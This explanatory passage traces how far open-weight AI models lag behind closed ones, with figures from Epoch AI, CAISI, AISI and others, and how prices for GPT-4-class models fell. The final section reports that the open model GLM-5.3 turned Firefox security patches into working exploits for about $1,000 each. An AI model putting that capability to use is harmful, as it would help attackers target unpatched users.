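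Such synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another, also helps followers move quickly. Willison noted that Meta had used more than 25 million synthetic examples in the last stage of training Llama 3.3 70B. A company can also train on the answers of a competitor's stronger model, which is a form of distillation. Cloutier and colleagues think this makes it even harder to keep an advance secret, because rivals can learn from every public model.

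Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that distillation gets too much attention. Companies now improve their models largely by having them practise in training environments, which are simulated tasks that a computer can mark. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and their followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later for much less. If he is right, followers will always be somewhat behind but will spend much less. He expects them to struggle more in fields such as law and accounting, where the data is harder to get.

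### Measuring the gap since 2024

Since 2024, most attempts to measure the gap have compared the best open-weight model with the best closed one. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, it put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it put the average for 2026 so far at four months, or 8 points. The one-year estimate predates the ECI, so the fall to three months partly reflects a new method.

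For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better, and counted the days since. The test was generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

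For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by 18 November 2025, so by the stricter test Kimi was at least five months behind on its first day. By 28 May it was more than six months behind, because no better open model had replaced it in the index. The lag shrinks with each strong open release and then grows again, which is one reason headlines about it differ.

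If Epoch AI used a similarly generous test in October 2025, that would help explain why it found an average lag of only three months. The average covers 2023 and most of 2024, when open models were taking 16 months to match GPT-4.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, deliberately or not, much more easily than on a private one. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Part of that difference may arise because testers, to keep their questions secret, often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

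That problem does not explain the results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In spring 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it had rented, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of them private, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a public maths test, but lost to it by 60% to 44% on CAISI's private programming test.

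CAISI combined its results with a method that psychologists use to mark exams. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results, using this formula:

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task where DeepSeek had an even chance, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in an American lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

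The lag also depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was four months behind on short hacking exercises. It was nearly seven months behind on simulated multi-step attacks, though AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of the ECI.

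How much less an open model can do depends on the pace of progress as well as the lag in months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the research organisation METR on the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model fails half the time. Mozilla put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. If the lag and the doubling time stayed the same, that ratio would hold, but the difference in hours would keep growing.

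Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues argue that each major advance by a leading company opens a new gap, which open models close in about half the time they needed before. They base this on only three cases. In the latest, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 but six months to match GPT-5.2, which had scored higher on the same tests. Only the shorter time is close to half of the eight and a half months they took to match o1. On the 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has widened since.

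Moonshot's newest models have made the gap look smaller than ever. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages in Arena's tests. Kimi K3 also outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on the composite Cloutier and colleagues used, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cybersecurity than the most recent frontier models.

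Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better still. On 23 October, Willison (2026) reported in the *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* section of his blog that it had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53. Moonshot had not yet published the weights but promised to do so by 4 November. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had scored so highly before compared with the leading models.

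In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) had drawn a trend line through scores on the same index and found that the gap would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not trust the prediction, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

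## Whether GPT-4 class models became a commodity

By June 2024 several companies were selling models of roughly GPT-4's quality, and Willison asked his audience what the world would look like now that such models were "effectively a commodity". He expected them to get faster and cheaper as competition grew. He did not define "commodity". Economists usually use the word for a good, such as wheat or crude oil, that buyers can get from many sellers, treat as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. GPT-4 class models soon had many sellers, and their price fell very fast. But they were never fully interchangeable, and the heaviest users kept paying for better ones.

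### The "no moat" memo

In the same talk, Willison said that OpenAI had lost its "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's term for an advantage that protects a company from competitors. AI developers had been arguing about moats for a year. On 4 May 2023, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked Google memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They warned that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer who had circulated it within Google in early April. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the memo the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while.

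Sernau based his argument on cost. After Meta's Llama leaked in March 2023, hobbyists began improving it with low-rank adaptation, which stores the changes to a model in far fewer numbers than the model itself contains. One person could adapt a model in an evening for about $100, and others could build on the result. Sernau wrote that hobbyists were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed course.

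For a year, the GPT-4 barrier was evidence against his argument. He cited comparisons of open models with ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but none with GPT-4, which was about three weeks old when he circulated the memo. In one test, users preferred a $100 model called Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. If cheap adaptations could overtake the best models, one should have matched GPT-4 within months. Thousands of these adaptations existed by the end of 2023, but none came close to GPT-4.

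The companies that matched GPT-4, such as Meta with Llama 3.1 405B, mostly trained large new models from scratch, which Sernau had called "the hard path". Sernau was right that free models would catch up, but he was wrong about how and expected it much too soon.

### How far prices fell

In his December 2024 review, Willison compared OpenAI's prices for a million input tokens. GPT-4 had cost $30 a year earlier. GPT-4o now cost $2.50, 12 times cheaper, and GPT-4o mini cost $0.15, 200 times cheaper.

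The first figure slightly overstates how much prices fell in 2024. OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 Turbo for $10 in December 2023, so a customer who had switched to it saw only a fourfold fall during 2024. The price of output, the text a model writes, fell only sixfold, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $10 for GPT-4o, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI was still charging $60 for the original model in December 2024, so customers had to change models to pay less.

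The 200-fold figure has a different problem, because GPT-4o mini was a smaller model and may not have been as good as GPT-4. Willison compared its abilities with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it easily beat, and did not say that it matched GPT-4.

A 2025 study by Epoch AI tried to hold quality constant. It combined prices with scores on six benchmarks, counting three input tokens for every output token, which puts GPT-4 at $37.50 per million. For each level of performance, the researchers went through the models in order of release and kept each one that was cheaper than every earlier model at or above that level. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

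log₁₀(price) = a − b × (years)

The price falls by a factor of 10^b each year. That factor ranged from 9 to 900 across the benchmarks and performance levels, with a median of 50. The steepest falls came after January 2024, and the median rose to 200 when the researchers used only data from after that date. They left out reasoning models, which write far more tokens per answer, so their token prices understate what they cost to use.

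The table shows the cheapest model in Epoch AI's data that matched the original GPT-4 on each of four tests.

| Test | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Date of price | Price per million tokens | Times cheaper than GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | $0.10 | about 375 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | October 2024 | $0.07 | over 500 |
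| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | about 310 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | about 210 |

Some of these tests are poor measures of GPT-4's overall quality. On HumanEval, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71% to GPT-4's 67%, so by that test a model at GPT-4's level already sold for $3.25 three months after GPT-4's release. But Willison called GPT-3.5 "hot garbage". On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored only 33%, when guessing among the four answers would get 25%. Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests, a practice Epoch AI thinks has become more common since 2024.

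MMLU is the hardest of the four for a small model to pass, because it tests knowledge of many facts. When Willison published his review, the cheapest model in the data that matched GPT-4 on it was Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19, about one-seventeenth of GPT-4's price. DeepSeek V3, then a few days old and priced at $0.48, has no MMLU score in the data but would probably have qualified. Five weeks later, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched GPT-4's score at $0.18.

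GPT-4o mini scored lower than GPT-4 on MMLU, but it matched GPT-4o on a maths test. Its Arena rating was 87 points above the original GPT-4's, which means it would be expected to win about 62% of the votes between them. Willison's 200-fold price comparison is therefore fair for conversation and maths, but not for general knowledge. By February 2025, the price of matching GPT-4's MMLU score had also fallen by about that much.

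Prices fall much more slowly for a given type of product than for a given level of quality. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. However, the price of economy models halved only every 1.10 years, and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. These rates are probably slower than Epoch AI's because an economy model in 2026 is far better than the one it replaced. Customers have received much of the progress as better models at a similar price.

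Many jobs now cost very little for someone who needs only GPT-4's quality. Willison calculated that describing all 68,000 photos in his personal library with Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B would cost $1.68. At GPT-4's original prices, the same number of tokens would have cost about $938. The description he got for one photo, of butterflies at a feeder, was accurate enough to be useful.

Willison credited the falling prices to competition and greater efficiency, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters and GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion, nine times as many, which could account for most of the difference in price between them. However, Epoch AI based its estimate of GPT-4o's size partly on the model's low price, so the estimate cannot establish why the price fell. It also used the model's speed, since OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150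 tokens a second and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that companies had accepted lower profit margins, as they would in a price war, though it did not study the causes closely.

### Many sellers, and a few months of free access

Buyers had a choice by the end of 2024, when 17 organisations besides OpenAI had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. Open-weight models made the market more like a commodity market, because several companies could host the same model and compete to sell it. Meta did not set a price for its models, so Epoch AI used the median price across the companies that hosted them.

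For a while, ordinary users could use the leading models for free. OpenAI had given free users GPT-3.5 for a year, and Mollick thought this was causing people to miss why AI seemed so important to those who used the advanced systems. OpenAI made GPT-4o free in May 2024, and Anthropic made Claude 3.5 Sonnet free when it launched in June. Gemini 1.5 Pro was free too. Willison told his audience that almost anyone in the world could now try the leading models, and that a lot of people were about to have the wake-up call that developers had a year earlier.

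Free access to the best models ended in December 2024, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pro. The $200-a-month subscription was the only way to use o1 Pro, OpenAI's most capable model. Willison thought free access to the best models was unlikely to return, because reasoning models get better results by using more computing power on each answer, and somebody has to pay for it. But GPT-4 class models were still available for free, since ChatGPT Pro added a better model above GPT-4o.

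GPT-4 class models also became easier to run on personal computers. In January 2025, Mistral released Mistral Small 3, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. Willison wrote that it "appeared to pack the same punch" as Llama 3.3 70B, which had barely fitted on his laptop, while using around a third of the memory. He could now run a roughly GPT-4 class model and have enough memory left for his other programs. Models of 20 to 32 billion parameters kept improving through 2025, and he used them offline for small amounts of real work.

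In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Small 3 beats the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena but, like GPT-4o mini, falls short of it on MMLU. The lower MMLU score may not matter for summarising a document or rewriting an email, because the text already contains the facts.

### Whether buyers could treat them as interchangeable

For some purposes, one GPT-4 class model could replace another. In 2024, Anthropic added a feature to Claude that built small working web applications from written requests. GitHub and Mistral soon offered something similar, and a start-up built its own version on another company's hardware. By December, Chatbot Arena had a separate ranking for this kind of task. Willison took this as evidence that the feature was already a commodity, which any of the leading models could support.

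At first, models differed obviously in how much text they could accept. In 2023, most took 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the latter about 6,000 English words. Claude 2.1, which took 200,000, was the exception. By the end of 2024, every serious provider had a model that accepted at least 100,000 tokens, but Google's Gemini models took up to two million. Customers could choose among many models to ask questions about one book, but had far fewer options if they wanted to search a shelf of books in a single request.

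The differences between models grew in programming. Willison preferred Claude for code in 2024, and many other developers had strong preferences too. Coding agents came next. In these programs, a model writes code, runs it, looks at the result and tries again, and it may have to call other software dozens or hundreds of times without losing track of the task. Two models that answer a single question equally well can differ greatly as agents, because small differences in error rate compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes all 100 steps 90% of the time.

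Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 and said by December that it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Its customers could have chosen cheaper models, so they evidently cared about quality as well as price.

Most consumers did not compare models. At the end of 2025, Willison wrote that almost everyone had heard of ChatGPT but nobody knew what a language model was, and that OpenAI's apps still had far more users than Gemini or Claude. OpenAI had set the price of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month after a poll on the chat service Discord, and had not changed it since. In a commodity market, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to the cost. OpenAI instead improved the product and kept the same price while the cost of matching GPT-4's quality fell sharply.

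So OpenAI lost the technical moat Willison had in mind but kept a commercial one, because people already used ChatGPT. He had also expected OpenAI's store of ChatGPT conversations to give it an "impossible advantage" in training, but changed his mind when Anthropic built Claude 3.5 Sonnet without using its customers' data.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

The main objection to calling these models a commodity is that only an old level of quality became cheap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell very quickly, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. It also cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, but only 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder set of competition problems.

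Subscriptions show the same split. In 2025, $200 a month became a standard price for heavy users. Anthropic introduced a plan at that price, and Google charged $249 for its own. These plans were good value for people who ran coding agents, since buying the same tokens individually could cost much more. Willison had paid $100 a month for Claude and planned to move up to $200. He wrote that he had not yet tried a local model he trusted to run a coding agent on his laptop, and he stayed with the best hosted models for daily work. He hoped that a 2026 open-weight model and a new laptop with at least 128GB of memory might change that.

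OpenAI's own researchers are an extreme case. In September 2026, Willison reported OpenAI figures showing that its median researcher's use of coding agents had risen to about $600 a day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day in November. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found a recent growth rate consistent with that increase. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. At the early 2025 price of Gemini 2.0 Flash, $2,400 would buy about 13 billion tokens from a model of roughly GPT-4's quality.

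OpenAI calculated these amounts at list prices, and it presumably pays less to run its own models. Most of the increase must also come from greater use, since prices did not quadruple in two months. But greater use is part of the objection. Willison compared it to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource overall when it becomes cheaper to use. As tokens got cheaper, people found more demanding uses for them, and the total bill went up.

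The reply is that many tasks need no more than GPT-4's quality. In June 2024, Willison was already telling developers to build on Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which he considered slightly below GPT-4 class, because they were cheap. Describing photos, summarising a meeting or sorting customers' messages does not become more valuable just because a better model exists. The reply works for those tasks, but it does not help someone whose competitors use frontier models, such as a software company or a team defending a network against attack.

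The most expensive level of quality also gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI found in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, only four months after the release of o1-preview. It is therefore fair to say that GPT-4's level of quality has been a commodity since about early 2025, at least for everyday text work, though the best models available at any given time have never been one.

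### Control by one group, and restrictions on use

Willison's fear that one group would control models of GPT-4's quality no longer applies. Downloaded copies make that permanent, because anyone who has Llama 3.3 or Mistral Small 3 on a laptop can keep using it whatever Meta or Mistral decides. Competition alone would not have done so, since companies can merge, raise prices or withdraw their products.

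The supply of new open-weight models is less secure. Meta's Llama models were the most popular in 2024, but Willison found Llama 4 disappointing in 2025 and too large to run on his laptop, and he could not tell whether Meta would release any more. By the end of 2025, the five highest-ranked open-weight models on one index all came from Chinese companies, and OpenAI's best was sixth. A wide choice of models still depends on a fairly small number of companies continuing to publish them. Access to frontier models depends on even fewer companies and on being able to pay, since a day's work can cost thousands of dollars.

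The permanence that protects users from a monopoly also makes it very hard to restrict what a model can do. A company that sells access through its own servers can refuse a request or close an account, but it can't control a copy on someone else's machine. In 2023, Sernau told his colleagues that their control over how people used AI was "a fiction", because anyone with bad intentions could use an open model instead. He was exaggerating, because open models were much weaker then, but his point has become stronger as they have improved.

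In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. If GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months behind closed models is typical, keeping a dangerous ability inside closed models gives defenders about half a year. Once the weights are public, defenders have to reduce the harm in other ways, in this case by delivering a fix to users no later than they publish it.
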